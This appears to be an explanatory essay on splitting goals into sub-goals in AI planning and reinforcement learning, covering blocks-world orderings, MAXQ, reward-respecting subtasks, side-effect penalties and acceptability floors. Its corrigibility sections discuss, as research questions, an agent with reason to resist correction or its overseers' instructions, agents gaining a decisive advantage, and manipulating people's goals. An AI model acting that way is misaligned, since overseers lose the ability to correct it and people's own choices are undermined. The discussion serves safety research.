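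Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld extended Korf's classification in 1994 to explain such differences. They call sub-goals trivially serializable if the planner can solve them in any order without undoing its earlier work. Such sub-goals may still affect one another. For example, someone who has to collect a parcel and buy bread can do either first, but their walk to the bakery depends on whether they start from home or the post office. Sub-goals are laboriously serializable if some orders work but too many others don't, so a planner is likely to waste a lot of time on a bad order.

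Barrett and Weld compared three planners, one of which was a partial-order planner. All three quickly solved problems with independent or trivially serializable sub-goals, and problems with laboriously serializable or nonserializable sub-goals were intractable for all of them. However, the same sub-goals could be trivially serializable for one planner, laboriously serializable for another and nonserializable for the third. Barrett and Weld attribute the partial-order planner's advantage to sub-goals being trivially serializable for it more often than for the other two.

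The drawback of leaving the order open is that the planner has to keep track of many possible sequences at once and check whether any step could interfere with another. Minton, Bresina and Drummond found in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* that whether partial-order planning is superior can depend critically on how the program searches and on the structure of the space it searches. It therefore seems wrong to judge whether two sub-goals are separable without considering how the planner represents an unfinished plan.

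### Finding an order that works

Serializable sub-goals would cause little trouble if the right order were easy to find. Koehler and Hoffmann (2011), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, distinguish two reasons for achieving one sub-goal before another. Suppose the planner has just achieved P but not Q. If no plan can now achieve Q, the ordering is forced, and the planner must achieve Q before P or at the same time. If the planner can still achieve Q, but only by destroying P at least temporarily, putting Q first is merely reasonable. Each condition must hold in every reachable state where P has just become true and Q is still false.

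The three blocks fit the definition of a reasonable order. Once A is on B, the planner can't put B on C without taking A off, so B on C should come first. The order isn't forced, because the planner can always take the tower apart and start again. It is also incomplete, because it doesn't include moving C off A before putting B on C.

Koehler and Hoffmann prove that deciding whether either kind of order holds is, like identifying landmarks, as hard as planning itself. They turn an arbitrary planning problem into a question about order by adding actions that first make P true and then set up the problem, and a final action that makes Q true once the problem is solved. Q can then follow P only if the problem has a solution, so a method that could always find the right order could also tell whether any such problem has a solution.

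In practice, they use a quicker test that finds only some of the reasonable orders. It checks whether every action that could achieve Q without destroying P needs a condition that can't hold while P is true. To put B on C, for instance, the hand has to be holding B, which is impossible while A is on B. Their program uses the results to arrange the sub-goals in an agenda, and the planner first achieves one group, then that group and the next together, and so on. On certain types of problem, this reduced the computing time exponentially.

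Most of the work may remain after a planner finds the order in which to pursue its sub-goals. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* shows that a problem with n serializable sub-goals can require a solution whose length grows exponentially with n. Each sub-goal stays achieved once the planner reaches it, but reaching it may take a very large number of steps.

Planning can also be hard for reasons other than clashes of Sussman's type. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) prove that finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. They trace the difficulty to deadlocks, in which several blocks each have to wait for another to move before they can go to their final positions. A simple step-by-step strategy easily finds the shortest plan for any problem without deadlocks, even one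 that contains a Sussman anomaly. This is rather surprising, since researchers had used the blocks mainly to illustrate such clashes.

The best evidence on how often sub-goals can be pursued one at a time comes from a large test of standard planning problems. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner split every problem with several sub-goals into problems with one sub-goal each, producing 37,921 problems. They then ran a search program that uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached. At first, the program keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that no earlier state in the search contained. If the search fails, the program starts again and also keeps states with a new pair of facts, then a new set of three, and so on.

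On average across the types of problem, single facts were enough for 37% of the problems and pairs for another 51%. The program solved 34,627 problems, while an ordinary search that explored states in order of their distance from the start solved 8,762. Most sub-goals were therefore fairly easy alone, and these problems were hard largely because several sub-goals had to be achieved together.

Lipovetzky and Geffner next gave a version of the program the original problems, with all their sub-goals. It searches until it achieves one sub-goal, keeps that one, searches from there until it achieves another, and continues until it has them all. Before it accepts a new sub-goal, it makes a rough check that it won't have to undo the ones it has. With the three blocks, this check rules out both putting A on B first and putting B on C while C is on A. The search continues until B is on C and C is on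 the table, and then one more move finishes the tower.

This program solved 819 of the 1,150 problems. A standard search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance solved 789, usually with longer plans. But the results varied greatly by type of problem. Working on one sub-goal at a time, the program solved all 50 block-stacking problems but only 3 of the 30 from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The standard search solved 23 of the 30. The program can't go back once it has accepted a position that makes the rest of the puzzle impossible. Block-stacking doesn't have such dead ends, because the planner can always unstack the blocks.

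These results suggest that pursuing sub-goals in turn is a good strategy when mistakes are reversible and a program can check that it isn't about to trap itself. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) uses a similar standard, under which a division of a problem is good if each smaller problem is easy by Lipovetzky and Geffner's measure and the planner can solve them greedily on its way to the goal.

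### Subtasks that a program can reuse

All these planners start with a full description of their actions. A reinforcement learning program usually has to discover by trial and error what its actions lead to. This is slow when the task is long and the reward comes at the end, because the program learns the value of the last steps first and has to work back to the start. Dividing the task into shorter subtasks helps, especially if the program can learn a subtask once and use it in several places.

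Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates the idea with a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to one of them. Each action has a reward of -1, delivering the passenger earns 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger illegally has a further reward of -10. The programmer divides the job into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger. Both use a third subtask, driving to a given place.

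A subtask in MAXQ consists of a condition for ending it, a set of actions it may use, and a pseudo-reward that rates how desirable each possible ending is. The actions can include other subtasks. The pseudo-reward guides the learning of the subtask but isn't part of the real reward for the overall job. It is typically 0 for endings that achieve the sub-goal and negative for all others.

The name MAXQ refers to the way the method breaks up values. For a task i in state s, the value of starting with subtask a is

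Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V(a, s) is the expected reward while the program carries out a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward afterwards, while it completes i. Suppose the taxi is three squares from the passenger, who wants to go five squares. Getting the passenger takes three moves and a pickup, so V is −4. Delivering the passenger takes five moves and a putdown and earns 20, so C is 20 − 6 = 14. The value of the whole job is −4 + 14 = 10. The −4 divides in the same way, into −3 for driving to the passenger and −1 for the pickup that completes the subtask.

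This separation lets each subtask ignore facts that don't affect it. The whole problem has 500 states, because the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be at any of the four places or in the taxi, and there are four destinations. But to drive to a given place, the program needs only the taxi's square and which of the four places to head for, which gives 100 combinations. While fetching the passenger, the program can also ignore the passenger's destination.

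### The nearest door

The taxi loses nothing by treating its subtasks separately, but a robot in a room with two doors may end up taking a longer route. Suppose the robot should reach its goal in as few steps as possible. One door is three steps away, and the goal is another twelve steps beyond it. The other door is five steps away, and the goal is another four steps beyond it. If the programmer creates a subtask for leaving the room and treats both doors as equally good ways to finish it, the locally best policy is to take the nearer door. The whole route then takes 15 steps, while going through the farther door would have taken 9.

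Dietterich calls the result recursively optimal, meaning that the policy for each subtask is the best one given the policies of the subtasks it uses. Taking the nearer door is the best way to leave the room, and the twelve-step route is the best way to reach the goal from there. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best overall policy possible with the given division into subtasks. In this example, it leaves the room in a way that is worse for that subtask alone.

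The three blocks show the same difference. Suppose a program has one subtask for getting A onto B and another for getting B onto C, and each runs until it succeeds. If each subtask reaches its own sub-goal in the fewest moves, the program needs at least five moves to build the tower, whichever subtask it starts with. A hierarchically optimal program needs only three. Its subtask for getting B onto C first moves C to the table, which is unnecessary for that sub-goal but saves moves later.

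Dietterich notes that the problem doesn't arise if a subtask can end in only one state. If the room had a single door, the robot would always leave from the same place, so nothing it did inside could affect the rest of the route. Fetching the passenger always ends with the taxi at the passenger's location and the passenger on board. But "B on C" is true both when C is on the table and when C is on A, and the quicker way to achieve it leaves C on A, which is the worse of the two. So one reason a sub-goal can be hard to separate from the rest of a plan is that its description leaves out something the later steps need.

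A programmer could fix the two-door problem by changing the pseudo-rewards. If the near door counts as −12 and the far door as −4, the totals for leaving the room become −15 and −9, and the robot chooses the far door. Dietterich mentions this remedy but points out that it makes more work for the programmer, who has to estimate how desirable each ending is. It also ties the subtask to one goal. If the goal moves next to the near door, the robot will keep going to the far one until somebody changes the pseudo-rewards.

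Recursive optimality lets the robot learn "leave by the nearest door" once, without knowing where it will go next, and use it on any errand. The taxi can likewise use the same driving subtask before and after it picks up the passenger. A hierarchically optimal subtask may need a different policy for each context. An office manager makes a similar trade-off by telling everybody to book the cheapest train, which saves a lot of discussion but occasionally makes someone late for a meeting.

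Dietterich proves that, under suitable conditions, the MAXQ learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1. In his experiments, it converged much faster than ordinary learning without subtasks, provided that irrelevant facts were left out of each subtask. When they were included, MAXQ performed about as well as a rival hierarchical method, or worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving information about the surroundings out of the subtasks, which also makes them vulnerable to the two-door problem.

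Other methods guarantee a hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best one that the division allows. Some use options, each made up of a policy and a rule for when to stop following it. If a programmer supplies the options, the learning program only has to learn how best to combine them, but the programmer has to work out each policy in advance. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best one possible, since a bad division can rule out the best route. Dietterich's method can sometimes improve on its own division by using the learned values to choose again at every step, instead of finishing each subtask first. The program then has to learn values for many more situations, which takes more exploration and memory.

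### Subtasks that count the original reward

A subtask can also go wrong on the way to its sub-goal, even if there is only one place where it can end. The usual subtask for reaching a doorway gives the learner −1 per step and nothing else, so the learner takes the shortest path whatever lies along it. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a subtask should instead keep the reward of the original problem. The learner collects this reward until it stops, and then receives a stopping value based on how good its final state is for the main task, with an added bonus for having achieved the sub-goal. In simplified form, the subtask is to maximise the expected value of

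original rewards until stopping + estimated value of the final state + stopping bonus,

with later amounts discounted as usual.

Without the bonus, the subtask would be more or less the same as the main task, and solving it would probably teach the program nothing new. To set the bonus, they describe each state by a list of features, such as being in the doorway, and estimate the state's value by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. If x is the amount of the chosen feature, w its present weight, and w̄ one of the highest weights it is likely to have, the stopping bonus is (w̄ − w) × x. The program thus prepares for times when the sub-goal will be especially valuable, even if it isn't now. If the feature's weight never changed, the program could learn it once and would have no use for the subtask.

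They first tested the idea in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a single opening, which they call the hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a region where every step gives a reward of −1. The penalty for even one step there outweighs the reward for the goal, because the goal comes later and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The best route goes around the region and reaches the goal on the eighteenth step, so its return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

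The program learned two options for reaching the hallway. The one learned from a shortest-path subtask went straight through the costly region, while the one learned from a reward-respecting subtask with an optimistic weight of 1 went around it. In the second room, if the agent was already near the goal, the reward-respecting option would abandon the hallway, because going on to the goal was worth more than turning back for the bonus.

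Sutton and colleagues then tested how much each option helped with planning. The planner repeatedly estimated the value of a state by looking ahead from it, using either the four single-step moves alone or those moves and one of the options. An option lets the planner look ahead to the end of a whole stretch of behaviour at once. Adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than using single moves alone, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

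This may be partly because the shortest path to the hallway was rarely part of a good route to the goal, so the planner spent time evaluating an option that was seldom useful. Adding the option also meant that the planner had to look ahead five times per state instead of four, but the reward-respecting option added the same work and planning with it was still much faster.

The bad sub-goal wasted time, but all the planners eventually found the best policy. They evaluated each option by the rewards it would actually bring, and could choose a single move over the shortest-path option whenever the move was better. If the agent had been forced to use that option to get through the first room, it would have received the full penalty for crossing the region. It is therefore much safer to make a sub-goal optional for a planner than to require it.

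The size of the bonus also matters. Sutton and colleagues tried optimistic weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 100, the reward-respecting option took the shortest path, because each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the hallway by about 1% of 100, which is nearly as much as the penalty for a step in the penalised region. At 10, the behaviour was in between. At 0.1, the option avoided the region but was less directed towards the hallway once it was in the second room. Planning with it was fastest at first but slower in the long run. An agent that keeps the original reward can therefore still neglect the main goal if the bonus is large enough. But the bonus here belongs only to the subtask, so the planner leaves it out when it evaluates the whole route. If a designer instead added a sub-goal bonus to the main reward, the planner would include it.

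In a larger test, the grid had four rooms and four hallways, and the agent moved in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. The program learned one reward-respecting option for each hallway. Sutton and colleagues compared these with shortest-path options, eigenoptions, and options learned by the option-critic method. Eigenoptions come from the layout of the environment and ignore the main reward. The option-critic method has no separate subtasks and learns its options directly from the main reward.

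Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. The option-critic came last even though it was the only one of the other three to use the original reward. This was partly because it had learned accurate values only for the states its options usually visited, while the planner updated states from all over the grid. It also didn't reward its options for stopping anywhere in particular, and it rarely produced four distinct and useful ones. Counting the original reward therefore isn't enough to make a good subtask, which also needs its own sub-goal.

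Planning with single moves alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of every method that used options. That lead may not mean much, because the comparison used the planner's own estimates of value, and some of those were higher than any policy could achieve. Both grids were also small enough for the program to learn accurate models of its options, and the experimenters had chosen hallways as the sub-goals in advance. The tests support keeping the original reward once somebody has picked a sensible sub-goal, but they provide much less evidence about how a program should find one for itself.

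## What a sub-goal inherits from the rest of the plan

A subtask that keeps the original reward gives a learner a reason to avoid losing reward on the way to its sub-goal. People take most such losses into account automatically. Someone who goes out for milk tries not to crash the car, even if nobody told them not to. An inherited constraint is a limit like this one, which comes from the rest of the plan rather than from the sub-goal. In January 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued that inherited constraints could be the basis for a safer kind of AI.

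### From one cake to a restaurant

The argument starts with a baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker doesn't mind. But if it melts just after the baker has fetched the cocoa, there will be no cake. The sub-goal of fetching cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, such as not smashing the eggs or spilling the milk.

Suppose the baker is certain to get cocoa by rushing to the shop, but has a 30% chance of knocking the only eggs off the counter on the way out. Leaving carefully keeps the eggs safe, but gives only a 90% chance of getting cocoa. Rushing is then the better way to get cocoa, but it lowers the chance of a cake from 90% to 70%. If there are more eggs in the fridge, rushing is better for the cake too. The limit on how the baker should pursue the cocoa therefore depends on the terminal goal and on what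 is in the kitchen.

Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. A customer orders a chocolate cake, so baking one is a sub-goal. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so has reason to spare any ingredient or tool that a future dish might need. Other cooks are also at work, so if the chef uses some eggs, the chef should put the rest back where the others will look for them or tell them where they are. The limits on the sub-goal now include being predictable and leaving information for others.

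Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any goal in a restaurant, an example of what alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. Someone who wanted only this one cake might take the plates and counters before anyone else could, while a chef who bakes it for the restaurant's sake has reason to leave them free, and even to wipe down a counter for a colleague.

Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds a lot like corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains the term as "able to be corrected" and traces it to a 2014 proposal for AIs that reliably help their programmers even when the AIs' goals aren't quite right yet. *Simplifying Corrigibility* defines a corrigible agent more narrowly, as one that doesn't resist changes to its goals. The chef's good habits don't guarantee this. A tidy and predictable chef who wants the restaurant to succeed has a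 reason to resist the new owner's instructions if the chef thinks the owner will ruin it.

Wentworth and Lorell end more ambitiously, by asking why an AI would need a terminal goal at all. If plates, counters and money were the only things that most goals in the restaurant required, a cook who kept them available would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever the others wanted. An AI might do the same for the resources that most goals in the world require. A general-purpose mind has to handle sub-goals anyway, so perhaps its top-level goals could have the same form, with the same limits built in.

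### Whose goals count

They concede that a chef who cares only about the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. The chef's limits also do little to protect the cockroaches in the kitchen, as a commenter on the post observed. Another commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others saw no harm in it because there was nobody within hundreds of metres, but the commenter was worried about the squirrels. An agent has no reason to avoid obstructing someone's goals unless it takes those goals into account.

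One objection in the discussion is that the cooks cooperate because they share an ultimate aim, whether or not their immediate goals are instrumental. This seems right. Two friends who both want, for its own sake, to give a third friend a cake will tell each other where the eggs are. Two rival caterers in the same kitchen may hide the eggs from each other, even though baking is only a sub-goal for both.

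Opposition can also reverse the limits that a sub-goal inherits from the rest of the plan. One commenter argued that the reasoning fails in law enforcement and war, where an agent has to achieve its sub-goals against people who are trying to stop it. An opponent who can predict the agent's actions can exploit them, so the agent has reason to be secretive and distrustful, and to take resources from elsewhere. Its methods may also be indiscriminate, as bombs are. Someone replied that an AI doing alignment research would face much less opposition than a police force or an army. That would make the idea useful for some of the jobs people want AI to do, but not all.

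According to another comment, the argument fails once any agent has a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. This is true of limits that exist only because other people could retaliate or stop cooperating. But a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed needs eggs for tomorrow, no matter how powerful the chef becomes. Limits that come from a shared goal would remain, but a powerful AI might not share that goal.

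### When the limits lapse

The cake and restaurant examples differ in how long the goal lasts, as well as in whether baking is a terminal goal. The baker's goal ends when the cake is done, while the restaurant has to keep succeeding. Until the cake is done, the baker has good reason to protect the oven. If the cocoa is only for this cake, the limits on how the baker fetches it also end when the cake is done. A person whose terminal goal was to have a working kitchen every day would never let the oven melt. This suggests that much of the difference Wentworth and Lorell attribute to whether a goal is terminal or instrumental comes from how long the goal lasts. The baker is also unusual in having only one terminal goal, with no minimum conditions such as leaving the kitchen usable.

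Even in a plan that goes on indefinitely, pursuing one sub-goal sometimes has to interfere with others. A commenter pointed out that a head chef might close the restaurant for renovation, which makes all the other cooks' sub-goals temporarily impossible. Solving a Rubik's Cube similarly requires undoing some earlier progress. "Never make another sub-goal harder" is therefore too strict. The chef should make one harder only when the restaurant gains enough from it, and can judge that only by keeping the restaurant's success in mind.

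An agent also has to know about the rest of the plan. An assistant who goes out for cocoa may break the last eggs without realising that tonight's soufflé depends on them. The three-block tower goes wrong in the same way, because the sub-goal "B on C" doesn't imply that someone will need A later.

An earlier post, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, suggests why an agent might manage with little knowledge of the rest of the plan. People often leave gaps in their plans that they expect to fill without changing much else. Someone may plan to decorate an apartment with paintings, for instance, and decide later how to hang them. If most gaps are like this, a helper filling one can mostly avoid trouble by not disturbing anything outside it.

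It is unclear how often plans divide so neatly. One commenter on the 2025 post had tried splitting personal goals into smaller and smaller ones and found no natural pieces, but later considered this weak evidence. Another noted that objects mostly affect what is near them, so moving an object changes what it can affect. On that view, a cook can bake a cake without thinking about most of the kitchen only because the equipment is in its usual place and in good condition. The cook should leave it that way so that others can plan as easily.

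### Checks, limits and prices

An agent can protect the rest of its plan in two ways, which a commenter explained using the example of a company that builds factories to make paperclips. The company can check each action against the final goal, for example by asking whether a factory will lead to more paperclips. Or it can follow general limits, such as making only local and reversible changes, and then work on the factory without thinking about paperclips. Checking takes a lot of computation when many sub-goals are in progress at once, because the agent has to consider combinations of actions, and even ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 combinations.

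Only general limits could work for an agent with no terminal goal, because it has nothing to check its actions against. The same commenter doubted that such limits would work well, since they tend to be either too weak to stop a clever agent or so strict that the agent can't do anything. A strict rule against irreversible actions, for example, would forbid cracking an egg. The commenter preferred an agent with a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, which stops and asks the person in charge when it might be going too far. But Wentworth and Lorell's agent may have no one in charge to ask.

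Prices may be a more flexible solution. A commenter imagined a very capable AI that sets internal prices for iron ore, hours of robot labour and everything else it uses. It then judges each sub-goal by

benefit of the sub-goal − sum over resources of (price × amount used).

Suppose a cake brings the restaurant 5 and uses three eggs. If eggs are plentiful and each costs 0.5, the cake is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If tonight's soufflés depend on the same eggs, the price of each egg might rise to 4, which would make the cake worth 5 − 12 = −7. The cook then doesn't use the eggs for the cake, even though no rule forbids it.

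Another commenter connected this with the economic result that suitable prices can support any efficient allocation of resources. The result requires, among other things, that nobody's demand for a good depends on whether other people have it, which is clearly false for social media. Economists usually also assume that goods are divisible, and ovens are not. Another worry was that some effects are too complicated to price, such as damage to an AI's reputation in a society that reacts unpredictably. The reply was that the original post had used hard limits mainly as an illustration, and that an AI could instead respect whatever "property rights" turn out to be useful for many different goals.

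A price seems better than a ban because it allows the renovation. However, the price of an egg depends on how much the soufflé is worth, which depends on what the restaurant is for. An agent can use prices without knowing the terminal goal, as a junior cook does, but whoever sets the prices has to know it.

### Sub-goals all the way up

One comment described goals as points in a diagram, with an arrow from each goal to any goal it serves. Terminal goals have no arrows leading out of them. If an agent has a finite number of goals and none are terminal, anyone who follows the arrows must eventually return to a goal they have already visited. In the simplest such cycle, the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. Someone playing a video game may similarly kill monsters to gain experience, and want experience in order to kill more monsters. The commenter thought that people ultimately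 do this for some further reason, such as a desire for achievement, but that a designer might be able to remove that reason from an artificial mind.

The equation for value in reinforcement learning shows what would be missing. If A and B bring no reward of their own and each leads only to the other, then

v(A) = γ × v(B) and v(B) = γ × v(A), so v(A) = γ² × v(A).

If γ is less than 1, both values must be 0, so the cycle makes the goals worthless. If γ is exactly 1, the two values must be equal but can be any number, so the cycle leaves them undetermined.

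If a designer fixed the numbers, the agent would keep plates clean whether or not anyone needed them, which would make clean plates a terminal goal. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the proposed agent has an unusual terminal goal, perhaps "do the assigned task and leave widely useful things available to others". Such an agent might still be safer than one that wants a cake whatever the consequences. A later commenter asked what an agent with only instrumental goals would be optimising for, and found the proposal too vague to judge whether the results would be good.

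One critic predicted that such an agent would be fairly easy to build and would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. According to the reply, the agent would do so only if this didn't interfere with the sub-goals of a wide variety of terminal goals, and it would make the batteries easy for others to use. The critic also asked who would get to spend the money in the agent's pocket. Someone else answered that generally nobody could, since the agent would be using its resources for whatever people had asked it to do.

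How reassuring this reply is depends on which goals the agent considers. Many conceivable goals require energy and computers, but hardly any require breathable air or quiet evenings, so an agent that gives every conceivable goal equal weight will give very little to what people care about. If it considers mainly human goals, somebody has to specify which goals those are. One commenter hoped that the idea might at least make precision less important, so that designers could aim for a broad region of acceptable goals instead of one exact goal. That hope is more modest and more plausible than the hope of doing without terminal goals.

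### Judging a plan together with other plans

In *Evaluative Cognition*, John Pollock reached a similar conclusion about sub-goals without relying on a special kind of goal. He argues that agents should judge a plan by all its effects, including drawbacks and lucky side effects, and not only by whether it achieves its goal. Even the goal may be worth less as part of the plan than on its own. In his example, a friend offers someone vanilla ice cream only if they eat a dill pickle first. The plan gets them the ice cream, but the pickle makes it much less enjoyable.

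Pollock also thinks that an agent can't judge a plan separately from its other plans. Suppose someone has planned to visit a friend this afternoon when an important errand comes up. There is time for both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy. The visit alone might be worth 5, the errand alone 8, and both together 7. Adding the errand to the existing plan would then be an improvement, but running the errand and canceling the visit would be better still. Pollock therefore has the agent compare whole sets of changes, each of which may add some plans and withdraw others.

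Pollock argues that an agent needs goals because there are too many possibilities for it to choose the best complete course of action directly. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, they would combine into about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Goals help the agent find plans worth considering, and it can then evaluate each plan by estimating only what that plan would change.

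He simplifies the estimate further by letting the agent add up the values of separate features unless it knows of an exception. It then has to store only the exceptions, such as ice cream after a pickle. The car keys and petrol for the shopping trip would be another. This is a practical way to protect the rest of a plan without thinking through all of it, but it fails when the agent doesn't know about an exception, as when the assistant who knows nothing about the soufflé treats the last eggs as ordinary eggs.

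Pollock's agent does not need separate limits on its sub-goals, because smashing eggs already counts against any plan that involves it. However, Pollock bases value on how much the agent would like its situation if it were properly informed, so other people's plans matter only if they affect how much it would like that situation.

### Rewarding the ability to do something else later

An AI designer may not be able to give a program a full list of its future tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the program for staying able to do whatever tasks come next. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, because someone may later want it to put flowers in the vase.

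The program receives the ordinary reward for its current task plus an extra reward,

extra(s) = β × D(s) × sum over tasks i of F(i) × V(i, s).

Each possible future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Krakovna and colleagues made all states equally likely. V(i, s) measures how easily the program could do the task from its present state s. If the task takes n steps, V is γⁿ, so with γ at 0.9, V is about 0.73 for a task three steps away. V is 0 for an impossible task. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. β sets how much the future tasks matter, and the researchers chose the highest value that still let the program finish its current task.

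A common alternative was to reward a program for being able to return to its starting state. This works badly if the task requires something irreversible. A cook who has broken an egg for an omelette can't return to the start, so the cook loses the whole reward. After that, the reward gives the cook no further reason not to set the kitchen on fire. With the future-task reward, a burnt kitchen is much worse than a broken egg because it rules out many more tasks.

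But the extra reward also gives the program a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because eating it would make future tasks that involve the food impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the program's situation with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing. When nothing depends on chance, they replace V with the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, where m is the number of steps the task would take from the default situation. If the person would have eaten the food by default, γᵐ is 0, and the program gains nothing by saving it. They prove that, without chance events, no policy can earn more of this extra reward than the default policy.

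The default's starting point matters. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the program opens a door to leave for the shop, and if it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a default calculated from that moment gives the program no reason to close the door. They instead run the default from the beginning, when the door was shut and the vase was safe.

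The tests of the method used small grid games. In one, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it, and the program interferes if it takes the dish off the belt. In the others, the program can break a vase that is on the shortest path, or push boxes into positions it can't get them out of. The table gives the average number of times per game that the program interfered or caused a side effect.

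| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with default, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

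The exact method with a default avoided every problem in the four games it could handle. The neural network made the largest game manageable, but the agent still caused about one side effect each time it played, compared with three without the extra reward. The games are tiny, and the designers supplied the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues left open how to choose a default policy in general and how to avoid interference when chance is involved.

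Because the extra reward also counts at the end of the task, it discourages the baker from letting the oven melt after the cake is done. It is otherwise cruder than the chef's judgement, since when all states are treated as equally likely, being able to reach a flooded kitchen counts as much as being able to reach a clean one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which tasks matter.

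*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the extra reward depends on the program's own ability to complete future tasks. A robot that stored the eggs on a shelf only it could reach would therefore lose no reward, even though the other cooks could no longer get the eggs. *Be Considerate* instead considers how well others can be expected to do afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell also want their agent to act predictably and let others easily find out what it is doing.

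### Work since 2025

To make their idea exact, Wentworth and Lorell proposed dividing a class of problems into sub-problems, writing out the limits that each sub-problem inherits, and looking for limits that recur across many classes. In the three-block example, getting B onto C inherits the condition that A must be free to move afterwards. But this condition is specific to one tower, and it is unclear how many limits would recur. Wentworth and Lorell also suggested training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared goals, to see whether it learned to treat its goals as the chef does. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a general definition or such an experiment, although other writers have continued to cite the post.

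Few people have done any research on corrigibility. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, the researcher Max Harms said that effectively nobody was working on it full-time. Harms also wants to remove ordinary terminal goals such as curing cancer, because they give an AI reasons to resist correction. But he would replace them with corrigibility as the only goal, so his agent would have someone to answer to. He calls his approach extremely dangerous and would rather slow down AI development.

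Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, raises a difficulty for any agent that is supposed to stay out of people's way. People's goals are partly unsettled and others can change them, but it is hard in principle to tell when changing them is good advice and when it is manipulation. A cook who needs the last eggs could leave them for a colleague's soufflé or talk the colleague into making soup. Either way, the cook hasn't obstructed anything the colleague still wants to do.

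## Minimum acceptability conditions for goals and sub-goals

The limits that a sub-goal inherits protect only what the rest of the plan needs. A baker who cares only about making one cake has no reason to keep the oven from melting afterwards, unless someone adds a requirement that the kitchen stay usable. Such a requirement is an acceptability condition, or floor. It sets a minimum that a result must meet however well it scores on the objective, so a plan that ruins the kitchen fails even if it makes ten superb cakes.

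A minimum acceptability condition, or floor, is a rule about how much of something is enough. It usually protects something that people want for its own sake or need for their other plans, so it isn't a third kind of goal beside terminal goals and sub-goals. Nothing else can make up for falling below the floor, and the floor gives no reason to exceed it. For example, a bakery owner may insist on a usable kitchen without wanting the baker to spend all afternoon polishing it.

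### Conditions on results, moments and probabilities

Let g measure whatever the floor protects and let θ be the minimum. If a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, a floor can take three forms:

- a condition on the result: g(sₙ) ≥ θ
- a maintenance condition: g(sₜ) ≥ θ at every moment t from 0 to n
- a condition on probability: P(the plan succeeds) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the largest acceptable chance of failure.

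*Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) gives the example of delivering rocks to a depot, where three tons are better than two but less than two tons is useless. Two tons is therefore the minimum acceptable delivery, but the planner should still try to deliver more.

*Initial States and Goals*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a maintenance goal as one that must be true in every state the agent passes through, and adds that these are often safety goals. If a warehouse has to stay between 65 and 75 degrees from nine to five, a reading of 70 at five o'clock doesn't show that the goal was met, because the temperature may have been 100 at noon.

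Haddawy and Hanks also allow partial success at maintenance goals, which they score by adding up the value of each stretch of time. This works well for an office, where seven comfortable hours out of eight give the staff most of what they want. But a single hot hour would ruin a store of vaccines, so adding up the hours works badly there and the condition has to cover the whole day.

Few plans are certain to succeed, so planners often need a condition on probability as well. In *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman, 2013), the user supplies ε and the planner looks for a plan that achieves the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The user also has to decide what the probability applies to. If the warehouse has a 0.99 chance of being at the right temperature in each of the day's 100 periods, and the periods are independent, its chance of being at the right temperature all day is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, about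 0.37.

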